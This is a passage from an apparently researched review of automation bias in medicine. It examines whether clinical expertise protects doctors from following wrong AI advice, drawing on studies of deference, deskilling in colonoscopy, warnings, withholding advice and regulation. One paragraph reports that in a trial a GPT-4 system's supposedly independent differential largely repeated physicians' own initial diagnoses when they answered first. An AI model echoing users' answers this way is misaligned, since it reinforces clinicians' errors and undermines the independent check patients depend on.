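Siding with the machine in every disagreement is a sound policy, but it still produces harmful reversals. Over 10,000 cases, the clinician corrects 1,425 wrong answers and gives up 425 correct ones, which raises her accuracy from 85% to 95%. Yet her harmful reversal rate per opportunity is 100%, because she abandons her correct answer every time the machine is wrong. These harmful reversals make up about 4% of all cases. For a clinician who is right 80% of the time and a machine that is right 90% of the time, the figure would be 8%, within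 the range of 6 to 11% in the early medical studies. Rates like these are therefore not enough to show that clinicians rely on machines too much.

The more skilled a clinician is relative to the machine, the less she should defer to it. When a machine with 95% accuracy disagrees with a clinician who is right 70% of the time, the machine is right in 89% of cases. If the clinician is right 98% of the time, the machine is right in only 28% of their disagreements. A specialist who had good reason to overrule the software of twenty years ago may have good reason to follow today's, even if she is no worse at her job. She should also defer more on hard cases, where she is less sure of her own answer.

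Clinicians and machines often struggle with the same cases, so their errors are probably not independent. Suppose both are wrong on 300 of the 10,000 cases instead of 75, while their overall accuracies stay the same. Then only the machine is right on 1,200 cases and only the clinician is right on 200, so the machine is right in 86% of their disagreements. Shared errors strengthen the case for siding with the more accurate of the two, because many of the machine's mistakes no longer cause a disagreement. But they also make agreement less reassuring, because the share of agreed answers that are wrong rises from 0.9% to 3.5%.

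Acting on the more likely diagnosis isn't always best for the patient. A doctor who thinks the machine is probably right to rule out a fracture may still order another X-ray, because missing a fracture would do more harm than an unnecessary image.

There is some evidence that clinicians who accept a lot of wrong advice may still defer too little. In Yi and colleagues' study of ear disease, junior residents accepted more wrong advice than their seniors, but they would have done even better if they had copied the system every time.

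However, clinicians can apply a sound rule to inaccurate estimates, as the least experienced radiologists in the Cologne mammography experiment may have done when they overrated the system's accuracy. In a hospital, clinicians rarely know exactly how accurate they are, or the system is, on their own patients.

### Checking less when nothing goes wrong

A clinician who has checked a system many times and found no errors may reasonably decide to check less often. But she then sees fewer of its errors, which makes it look more reliable than it is. Suppose a system is wrong on 2% of cases. If she checks all of the first 50, she has a 36% chance of finding no errors. If she then checks one case in five, she will find about one of the roughly five errors the system makes in the next 250 cases.

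In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) review experiments on automation bias. They distinguish it from complacency, which they say arises when people have several tasks and their own work competes with the automated task for attention. They conclude that attention is central to both.

They conclude that complacency and automation bias occur in both novices and experts. They write that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals and cannot be prevented by training or instructions.

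Automation bias can occur in both novices and experts and still be twice as strong in one group, as the later experiments with medical images suggest. Practice with a system that is nearly always right might not help, because it mostly teaches people that they can trust the system and gives them few chances to learn what its errors look like.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied experienced users in a 1998 experiment with pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which computer displays replace most of the dials. The pilots flew simulated flights with opportunities for omission and commission errors. The researchers also varied how accountable the pilots were for their performance, but this made no significant difference.

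Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who felt accountable for their performance and their use of the automation were more likely to double-check it and less likely to make errors. The researchers looked for this pattern only after the experiment, and it may mean that careful people both feel accountable and check more. All the participants were pilots, so we can't tell from this result whether they did better than novices would have.

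The pilots also tended to "remember" cues that they would have expected to see but that had not been there. This suggests one way expertise could make automation bias worse. A physician who knows the usual signs of a disease may believe she has seen them once the machine names it, while a student who doesn't know the signs has less to imagine. The pilot experiment didn't test this idea on clinicians, but it would help explain how someone can look at the evidence and still miss an error.

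If inattention causes over-reliance, expertise should change where that over-reliance occurs. An expert may notice a wrong diagnosis on the screen at once because it conflicts with what she knows. But when the software fails to flag a problem, nothing on the screen conflicts with her knowledge, so her skill helps only if she keeps searching for problems herself.

The evidence from screening only partly fits complacency as an explanation. The readers in Taib and colleagues' eye-tracking study missed many more cancers when the software had not marked them, but they searched the images almost as much as before. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) argue that complacency is often too simple an explanation. They say that how a person uses a computer's help depends on the case, the person's skill and the computer's design, and that what looks like complacency may be a complicated decision under uncertainty.

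### Trust in the machine and in oneself

Clinicians don't know how accurate the machine is or how accurate they are themselves, so they have to compare their trust in the machine with their confidence in themselves. According to Rosbach and colleagues, Lee and Moray found in 1992 that people are more likely to go along with automation when they trust it more than their own judgement.

Experts are usually more confident, so they are likely to defer less overall but more on cases that make them unsure. Suppose a radiologist's trust in a system is 7 out of 10, and her confidence in her own judgement is 9 on a routine X-ray and 4 on a rare tumour. She will probably keep her own answer on the X-ray and follow the system on the tumour.

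Deferring to a machine is a bias only if the clinician's trust in it or confidence in herself is misplaced. A skilled doctor who underrates herself will follow a machine that is less accurate than she is, while a senior doctor who overrates herself will keep her wrong answers as well as her right ones.

Some radiologists report very little willingness to defer. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* describes a survey of 65 radiologists who used software in their work to find bleeding inside the skull. Thirty-three agreed that they trusted the software when it matched their own reading, but only two agreed that they trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression.

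Their distrust may have been sensible. Only 21 agreed that the software correctly identified most bleeds, and only 12 agreed that false alarms were acceptably rare. But a survey can't show how they behaved when the software disagreed with them, and the radiologists in Gaube and colleagues' 2021 experiment often followed wrong advice despite their low opinion of the AI it supposedly came from.

The theory of technology dominance, which Arnold and Sutton proposed in 1998, predicts that people with little experience of a task are the most likely to over-rely on technology. In support, Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Dreiseitl and Binder, in which less experienced physicians were more likely to revise their diagnosis when a decision support system disagreed with it. They also cite research in which less confident people sought more advice.

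This evidence doesn't show whether less experienced doctors defer because the machine dominates their judgment or because deferring is sensible. They are wrong more often, so they ought to change their minds more often. Supporting the theory would require evidence that inexperienced doctors defer more than is good for them, and the junior residents studied by Yi and colleagues did not.

### The first answer on the screen

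Advice that arrives before a clinician has formed an opinion can also influence her through anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to the first information one receives. Tversky and Kahneman introduced the idea in 1974 with experiments in which even an irrelevant number shifted people's estimates towards it.

A machine's estimate is usually relevant, so a clinician who moves towards it is not necessarily anchoring. Rosbach and colleagues interpreted the model's influence on the pathologists' estimates as an anchoring effect, which was stronger under time pressure. But they also cite research suggesting that it is generally rational to move halfway towards independent, well-intentioned advice, and the pathologists came close to doing so.

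Changing the order of the same information gives a clearer test:

anchoring effect = average final estimate with advice first − average final estimate with advice second

Suppose a pathologist working alone would estimate 20% tumour cells, and the model's estimate is 60%. If she gives both equal weight, her final estimate should be 40% whether she sees the model's estimate before or after making her own. If her final estimate is 50% when she sees the model's first and 40% when she sees it second, the extra 10 points come from the order.

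Experts may be less prone to anchoring when they recognise a disease at a glance, since they reach their own diagnosis almost as early as the machine does. On a hard case they build up a diagnosis gradually, and the machine's suggestion may determine which evidence they look for. If anchoring explains why clinicians defer, expertise should therefore protect them mainly on familiar cases. So far, the effect of seeing the machine's suggestion first looks small or uncertain in clinicians, including the physicians in Xu and colleagues' study of skin disease.

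### Explanations that sound like evidence

Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that the fluent reasons a language model gives for its answers encourage people to defer to it. They focus on chain of thought, the text that some models generate before a final answer, which users may see in full or as a summary.

They argue that chain of thought resembles a person thinking, with phrases about weighing evidence and revising assumptions, which makes it natural to treat the system as something that can reason. In their view, people defer to the system if they also believe it is better placed than they are to reach the right answer. Human-like text alone isn't enough, because people don't defer to every human.

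The second belief may be stronger than the evidence supports. Lack and colleagues cite a systematic review in which very few of the studies claiming that AI outperformed clinicians were designed in a way that could support the claim. They also warn that people may assume an AI that performs well on a narrow task is competent much more broadly.

Lack and colleagues draw on a philosophical distinction that clarifies what is wrong with automation bias. A person can treat an adviser's opinion as more evidence to weigh, or let it replace their own weighing of the evidence. A patient may reasonably let a doctor's opinion replace their own judgment, but a doctor who defers to a machine in this way is no longer an independent check on its errors, even if the machine's opinion deserves a lot of weight.

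The reasons a model gives may not describe how it reached its answer, so Lack and colleagues want to discourage people from asking for them. But a reason can be useful to an expert even if it played no part in producing the diagnosis. If the reason given for a diagnosis of heart failure is fluid at the base of the lungs, a radiologist can look for the fluid. An explanation protects her less if it includes only true findings but omits the one that rules out the diagnosis.

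Expertise should therefore reduce deference to bad explanations when experts check them, but may do little otherwise. Lack and colleagues ran no experiment, and the evidence on physicians is mixed. GPT-4V's explanations did not clearly mislead physicians in the skin study. But citations look like evidence and take time to check, and in the 2026 study of 46 physicians, wrong answers with citations did far more harm than wrong answers without them.

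### Who gets the blame?

A clinician might also defer because overruling a machine looks bad if the patient is harmed. In March 2026, Penn State announced the results of a *Nature Health* study in which Bernstein, Bruno and colleagues gave 282 mock jurors an invented malpractice case. The radiologist in the case had missed an abnormality that the AI system detected. Nearly 75% of jurors found against the radiologist if he had read the scan once, and 53% if he had read it twice. If half the jurors saw each version, the difference of about 22 percentage points has a margin of error of roughly 11 points.

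In the team's earlier work, jurors judged a radiologist more harshly for missing something that AI had flagged than for missing it without AI, according to AJMC (2026), the news site of a managed healthcare journal. They were more likely to side with the radiologist if they knew the system's error rate. Bernstein suggests that people tend to overestimate AI's accuracy.

Doctors may judge their colleagues in a similar way. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, described a cancer patient who was harmed after a doctor accepted or rejected an AI recommendation and gave her either the standard or a non-standard dose of chemotherapy. Participants in 2023 and 2024 rated the decision's reasonableness from 1 to 7.

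The study's main finding is that people considered it less reasonable for a doctor to reject AI advice to give the standard dose than to accept it. However, the doctor who rejected that advice also gave a non-standard dose, which could itself look unreasonable. Rearranging the published ratings separates the effect of the AI's recommendation from the effect of the dose.

| Who judged | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Non-standard dose, AI agreed | Non-standard dose, AI disagreed |
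|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,202 US adults | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| 1,358 German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| 248 German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

Ratings for the same treatment were always higher when the AI had recommended it, and four of the six differences were statistically significant. The largest was among physicians, who rated the non-standard dose 0.76 points higher when the AI had recommended it. Physicians' ratings matter in Germany because courts there rely heavily on medical experts. But every average was above the midpoint of 4, so people generally thought a careful doctor might overrule the AI.

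Blame should have most influence on doubtful cases. Suppose 75% of jurors would fault a radiologist who wrongly overruled the machine, and 50% would fault one who wrongly followed it (the second figure is invented). If the radiologist wants to minimise her risk, then:

overrule only if the chance that the machine is wrong > 75 ÷ (75 + 50) = 60%

Without the fear of blame, she would overrule the machine whenever she thought it was more than 50% likely to be wrong. The fear changes her decision only if she puts that chance between 50% and 60%. An expert will have fewer such cases than a trainee, but they will tend to be her hardest ones. With two readings, the 53% figure would lower the threshold for overruling the machine to about 51%, and blame would hardly affect her decision.

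There is little evidence that any of this changes what clinicians do. The jurors and cases were hypothetical, and Tacconelli and colleagues acknowledge that physicians don't simply choose whichever treatment carries the least legal risk. According to AJMC, nobody knows whether a second reading would reduce blame when the AI misses the abnormality. Clinicians in experiments also follow wrong advice even though no one can sue them for rejecting it, so blame can't be the main explanation for those results.

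### Learning from patients who recover

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether clinicians stop trusting bad advice once they see how their patients do. They ran two experiments with a total of 223 physicians. Each physician saw 60 fictional patients with an invented disease. A supposed AI system had labelled 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as less sensitive. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and then learned whether that patient had recovered.

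The labels were meaningless because the drug had the same effect in both groups. It helped everyone equally in the first experiment and helped no one in the second.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 105 | 118 |
| Average experience | 13.1 years | 10.6 years |
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| Gave the drug to "highly sensitive" patients | 89% | 78% |
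| Gave the drug to "less sensitive" patients | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" (0 to 100) | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "less sensitive" (0 to 100) | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

After seeing all 60 patients, physicians in the first experiment rated the system's reliability at 3.65 out of 5 on average. Neither this rating nor the physicians' general attitude to AI significantly predicted how they used the drug, which is evidence against the idea that conscious trust drives deference. The second experiment didn't measure perceived reliability.

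Following the system's labels made the labels look correct. In the first experiment, the average physician treated about 27 of the 30 patients labeled "highly sensitive" and 17 of the 30 others. Because the drug worked, about 19 patients in the first group would recover and 14 in the second. A physician who compared these totals would think that the system had identified the right patients. To check the labels, she would need to compare only the patients who received the drug, 70% of whom recovered in each group.

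Even that comparison would not have settled the question, because with 27 and 17 treated patients, the difference between the two recovery rates has a margin of error of about 28 percentage points. A physician who began with good reason to trust the labels could therefore reasonably still believe in a difference of 18 or 19 points, which the average ratings imply.

The physicians' error in the second experiment is harder to excuse. The average physician treated about 35 patients and left 25 untreated, and treated and untreated patients recovered equally often, with a margin of error of about 23 percentage points. Yet physicians rated the useless drug's effectiveness at 67.6 out of 100 for "highly sensitive" patients and 47.2 for the other group. Some may have thought they were being asked how many treated patients recovered, since the ratings for "highly sensitive" patients were close to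 70 in both experiments. But that wouldn't explain why they thought the drug worked less well in the other group.

In an earlier study, Vinas and colleagues found the same pattern in laypeople, even though the labels were not presented as the work of AI. Being a physician therefore seems to give little protection here, and the label itself may be the cause, rather than the belief that it came from a machine. But the disease was invented, so the physicians had no special knowledge of it, and the experiments don't test whether skill at the task protects against the bias. They also include no analysis by years of experience.

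The researchers accept that the physicians may have been sensible to defer. Doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, and these doctors probably assumed that someone had validated the system. Vinas and colleagues suggest that physicians with research training might be more inclined to test the labels.

Feedback in practice is usually worse than it was in these experiments. A radiologist who clears a mammogram because the software did not mark it may not learn of a missed cancer for years, if ever. Clinicians can therefore use a system for years without getting better at judging when it is wrong.

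### Do these explanations make expertise protective?

The explanations mostly differ in where they predict that experts will still defer.

| Explanation | Does expertise reduce deference? | Where experts should still defer |
|---|---|---|
| The machine is more accurate | Yes, if skill approaches or exceeds the machine's | Hard cases, or all cases if the machine is much better |
| Inattention | Only for errors that are obvious at a glance | Problems that the software does not flag |
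| Trust compared with self-confidence | Yes, even if the confidence is unjustified | Cases that make them unsure |
| Technology dominance | Yes | Unfamiliar tasks |
| Anchoring and fluent explanations | Partly | Cases in which the advice comes first or they don't check the reasons |
| Blame | Slightly | Close decisions |
| Failure to learn from outcomes | Not through medical experience alone | Systems whose errors stay hidden |

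Accuracy alone probably doesn't determine who defers, since senior clinicians in the two small studies, on aneurysms and autism, resisted wrong advice better than juniors who were about as accurate without the software. But reasonable deference could explain some missed cancers that seem to be due to inattention. If a system finds most cancers, an unmarked mammogram is good evidence that there is no cancer, and a skilled reader should be slower to recall the woman. That habit could have misled the readers in Taib and colleagues' study, because the system had missed unusually many of the cancers in their set.

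## What keeps an expert's checking effective over time?

Researchers have not yet found a safeguard that reliably keeps experts good at catching a machine's mistakes. A Polish study suggests that experienced doctors find less on their own after a few months of working with AI. But a heavier workload or different patients could also explain the result, and a later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Warnings on doubtful advice look promising, although it isn't clear whether they help senior doctors as much as junior ones.

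### Fewer adenomas after AI arrived

During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one, is a standard measure of how well endoscopists search. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared this rate before and after four Polish centres began using AI that marks suspected growths on the screen.

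The 19 endoscopists had an average of 27.6 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres introduced the AI at the end of 2021 as part of a trial in which it switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers could therefore see how endoscopists performed without AI during a period when they regularly used it on other patients.

| Colonoscopies | Number | Found at least one adenoma |
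|---|---|---|
| Before the centres had AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI switched off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI switched on | 734 | 25.3% |

Across the 1,443 colonoscopies without AI, the detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The number of advanced adenomas found, the kind most likely to become cancer, hardly changed, from 0.062 per colonoscopy before to 0.063 after. But these are so rare that the study could have missed a rise or fall of almost half.

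### Was AI the cause?

The endoscopists were much busier after AI was introduced. Colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the three months before to 1,382 in the three months after. Poland had suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Busier endoscopists may have searched more quickly, but the researchers had no data on how long each search took.

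The patients in the second period were also slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which should raise it. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma without AI were still 31% lower than in the first period. However, the researchers couldn't fully adjust for why patients had been referred, because they didn't know the reason for 37% of them.

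The results with AI also suggest that something changed besides the endoscopists' attention on days without it. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. Yet the Polish endoscopists found adenomas in fewer patients with AI (25.3%) than they had without it a few months earlier (28.4%), although that difference could be due to chance. If they had only paid less attention on days without AI, their rate with AI should have been higher than before. A heavier workload, healthier patients or a real loss of skill could have lowered their detection rates both with and without AI.

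Most of the fall in detection rate came from the five women in the study, whose rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 men's rate dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be due to chance. There is no obvious reason why AI would affect women so much more. The centres with the highest rates at the start also had the largest falls, which the researchers acknowledge could be regression to the mean.

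All four centres introduced AI within three weeks of each other, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed. A comparison with similar centres that had no AI would have helped rule this out. The study is a good reason to monitor endoscopists who use AI, but it doesn't establish that AI made them worse.

### Did the loss last?

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each endoscopist worked without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers recorded how often the endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

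| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced (over 1,000 colonoscopies) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced (100 to 1,000) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced endoscopists' rate was 1.1 points lower after AI than before it, with a margin of error of about 4 points. A lasting loss of six points therefore seems unlikely in this group, although they could have missed more small adenomas without lowering this rate.

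The Norwegian result doesn't necessarily contradict the Polish one, because the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that AI may weaken unaided searching only while people use it regularly.

The trial may also have been a weak test of whether experts come to depend on AI, because it did not help them find more polyps. If they mostly ignored its marks, they had little chance to become reliant on them. Other experts do seem to benefit from AI. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on a study of over 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals, in which the same brand of device raised adenoma detection for endoscopists of all skill levels.

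*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one Japanese hospital for three years after it installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. Detection in the rooms without AI did not decline. Endoscopists who already found adenomas in at least 25% of patients kept up their high rates without AI, while the rates of those who found fewer did not change significantly. However, endoscopists could have improved through ordinary practice over three years, which could hide a loss of skill caused by AI.

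A letter about the Japanese study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that endoscopists found more large adenomas in the group without AI, and found invasive cancer more than twice as often. The letter suggests that AI may distract endoscopists with trivial growths. But differences between the patients may be a better explanation, because patients were not randomly assigned to rooms and an invasive cancer is usually harder to overlook than a small adenoma.

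### Lost skill and automation bias

Loss of skill and automation bias are different problems, though the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* treats them almost as one. A clinician who has lost skill performs worse without the machine than she used to. Automation bias occurs while the machine is in use, and a radiologist could show it on her first day with a system by following wrong advice, before she has had time to lose any skill.

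The editorial also says that the Polish fall was largest among less experienced endoscopists. Budzyń and colleagues didn't report this, and their study included no inexperienced endoscopists.

Lost skill would make an expert a worse check on the machine even if she became no more willing to follow it. Ignoring wrong answers that she happens to correct after seeing wrong advice:

accuracy after wrong advice = baseline accuracy × (1 − harmful reversal rate)

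Suppose a specialist would get 85% of the wrong-advice cases right on her own, but abandons 24% of those correct answers after seeing the advice. She ends up right on about 65% of the cases. If her baseline accuracy then falls to 70% and her rate of harmful reversals stays at 24%, she ends up right on only 53%. A hospital that tracked only the harmful reversal rate would not notice the decline.

The Polish endoscopists may have lost attention rather than skill. An endoscopist who is used to having AI point out growths may search less actively when it is off, and could recover quickly after readjusting to working alone. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of such experienced endoscopists were unlikely to change much in a few months. They use this to dismiss the possibility that the endoscopists had simply changed over time, but it also makes it less likely that AI had eroded the endoscopists'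 skills so quickly.

Budzyń and colleagues cite two experiments that support the attention explanation. In one, people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was marking polyps. In the other, mammogram readers detected less when they expected help from AI. If attention is the problem, retraining experts to recognize adenomas would help little, and hospitals should instead look for ways to keep them searching.

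### Withholding bad advice

One possible safeguard is to hide advice that is likely to be wrong. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in an experiment on acute respiratory failure, replacing such advice with the message that the model "defers to you". They used the patients' known diagnoses to decide what to hide, so the system withheld every wrong score and only a few correct ones. A system in clinical use would have to estimate which of its scores were wrong without the diagnoses, and would probably do worse.

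| Measure, on the cases with unreliable scores | No AI | Scores shown | Scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unnecessary treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Clinicians lost 12 percentage points of accuracy when they saw the scores, and withholding the scores recovered only 5 of those points. Withholding them eliminated almost all of the extra unnecessary treatment, but clinicians still missed far more needed treatments than they did without AI. In acute respiratory failure, failing to treat a patient may be more harmful than treating one unnecessarily.

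Clinicians may have taken the message to mean that the patient didn't have the disease, although Jabbour and colleagues had tried to prevent this by making everyone confirm that the system might or might not have assessed the condition as present. Alternatively, the scores still displayed for the other diseases may have drawn attention away from the one the system left out. Either way, the errors resemble those radiologists make when they miss cancers that software leaves unmarked.

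The safeguard seemed to work better for people who had used decision support before.

| Correct treatment decisions | No AI | Scores shown | Scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had used decision support (78 clinicians) | 61% | 52% | 61% |
| Had not used it (181 clinicians) | 64% | 52% | 55% |
| Physicians (191, some in each group above) | 62% | 52% | 54% |

Clinicians who had used decision support recovered all of their lost accuracy. They missed 2 percentage points more of the needed treatments than they did without AI, compared with 13 points more for clinicians who hadn't used decision support. Clinicians familiar with these tools may have understood better that a missing score was not a negative result.

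But only 37 of the 78 familiar users were in the group with withheld scores, and each saw just three patients whose score was withheld. Their 9-point recovery has a margin of error of roughly 12 points, even if every decision is treated as independent. They were also more likely to be physicians, but that probably doesn't explain the recovery, because physicians as a whole regained only 2 of the 10 points they had lost. Withholding advice may therefore help people who know how such systems behave, but there is little sign that medical training alone is enough.

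### Warning clinicians about doubtful advice

A less drastic safeguard is to show a warning with the advice. Qazi, Ali and colleagues, who also ran the Pakistan trial of ChatGPT, tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026). They randomly assigned 72 physicians, all trained in AI, to work with or without the warnings. The physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious planted errors.

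Physicians in the warning group first learned how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, which gave them a realistic idea of how much to trust it. Each recommendation then came with an estimated accuracy and a coloured traffic light, both based on ratings from three other language models from different families. The warning group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group that saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

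This is the best direct evidence that a safeguard can help qualified doctors reason better when they use AI that makes mistakes. In the team's earlier trial, planted errors lowered scores by about 14 points, so warnings might undo roughly half of such harm. The comparison is rough because the trials used different versions of ChatGPT and different doctors.

The researchers planned to test their prediction that less experienced physicians would show more automation bias without the warnings and would benefit more from them. The abstract gives only the overall result, and the trial was probably too small to test the prediction well. If half of the 72 physicians were senior, the margin of error on the difference in benefit between senior and junior physicians would be about 12 points. Juniors would have to gain around 14 points and seniors 1 or 2 for the difference to be clearly distinguishable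 from chance.

Seniors may already notice most of the errors, so warnings might add little. But seniors may also make better use of a warning, because once they know something is wrong, they are more likely to find out what it is.

The traffic light is also a machine's output, and physicians may start to rely on it instead of checking. A green light on a wrong diagnosis could then do more harm than no light. This is most likely when several language models share an error, because the models behind the light may mark the wrong diagnosis green. A proper test of the safeguard would pair some wrong recommendations with green lights and compare how senior and junior physicians respond.

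### Is it worth judging first?

Judging a case before seeing the advice should give an expert an independent opinion to defend, but the evidence that this protects against automation bias is still weak. It made little difference in the Milan mammography experiment. Physicians in the skin disease study seemed to defer to the advice less when they answered first, but that result was very uncertain.

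In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested whether physicians did better answering before or after they saw an AI's analysis. The trial included 70 American physicians and used a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had set up to compare its diagnosis with the physician's. Physicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they answered before seeing the AI's analysis, and 85% when they saw it first. The difference between the two orders could be due to chance, and accounting for years of experience didn't change the result.

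On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). The AI scored 87% by itself, so anything that made physicians follow it more closely would usually have raised their scores. Everett and colleagues planted no errors and didn't measure resistance to wrong advice separately, so this result doesn't show that judging first fails as a protection.

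Judging first also took longer, at 688 seconds per case compared with 631. The 57-second difference was not statistically significant, but it rose to 92 seconds and became significant when the researchers excluded physicians who hadn't followed the instructions.

Even a minute per case can add up to a lot of work. Suppose that answering first stops a clinician from following 2 of every 100 pieces of wrong advice, about the difference in the Milan experiment, and that the system is wrong on 5% of cases. Answering first would then prevent one error in every 1,000 cases. At 57 seconds per case, that is almost 16 hours of extra work for each error prevented. A specialist who can form an opinion of an image in a few seconds would need much less extra time.

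The order can also affect the AI's output. In a sample of 58 cases from the trial, the AI's supposedly independent list included all of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when the physician went first, but in only 3% when the AI went first. The physicians' answers seem to have influenced the AI's list. A physician who sees her own mistake repeated may become more confident in it, so the system should produce its analysis before it receives hers.

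Having experts judge first gives them regular practice and leaves a record of their unaided answers, which may be the best reason to do it. A hospital could use that record to check whether their unaided accuracy was falling, and could save time by asking for a first answer on only a sample of cases. These trials did not test whether this preserves skill over several years.

### Practice, training and feedback

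Working without AI on some days may not be enough to keep an expert searching well. The Polish endoscopists did this, and their detection rate still fell, for whatever reason. The Japanese endoscopists also worked both with and without AI, but their detection rate did not fall.

Training in AI has limits too. In the Pakistan trial, planted errors misled the doctors despite their 20-hour course. Training might work better if clinicians practised on the system's actual mistakes. A radiologist whose system is wrong on 2% of cases would see 20 errors in about 1,000 cases, and she might recognise few of them. A hospital could give her the same 20 errors in a practice set of 40 cases, then show her which ones she had missed.

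That feedback matters because clinicians can see patients' outcomes and still not learn that the advice is worthless, as the experiments with an invented disease suggest. A practice set would have to include both wrong diagnoses and problems that the system failed to flag, since experts seem to need most help with the unflagged problems. But clinicians may be more alert in a test than on a normal working day, so good results wouldn't guarantee good checking in the clinic.

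### What regulators expect of the human

European and American rules both rely on a competent person to catch the software's mistakes. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, and override its output. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems, such as hospitals, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

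These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law has postponed the rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The later date is meant for AI in products that already need safety approval, which should include most diagnostic software.

In the United States, a 2016 law exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. Programs that analyse medical images don't qualify. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. In the 2022 version, the FDA warned that automation bias is more likely when software offers a single answer or when a clinician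 has little time.

A clinician who can review the reasons for a recommendation may not do so, or may not notice what is wrong with them. Physicians, for instance, accepted a language model's wrong answers even when the answers came with citations. Awareness of automation bias also seems a weak defence, since medical students relied on faulty alerts even after a warning about them.

The evidence for requiring competence is stronger, because experienced clinicians usually resist wrong advice more often than novices do. But a competent overseer will still miss many errors. Suppose a system is wrong on 50 of 1,000 cases, and a specialist would get 30 of those right on her own. If she gives in to wrong advice as often as the most experienced clinicians did in the image experiments (28% to 47% of the time), she will catch 16 to 22 of the 50 errors.

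A regulator therefore can't assume that a system is safe just because a specialist has the final say. *Augmentation or erosion?* recommends measuring clinicians' performance directly, with and without AI. For a hospital, that would mean testing its specialists on cases its own system gets wrong, and testing them again after they have used the system for a year or two.
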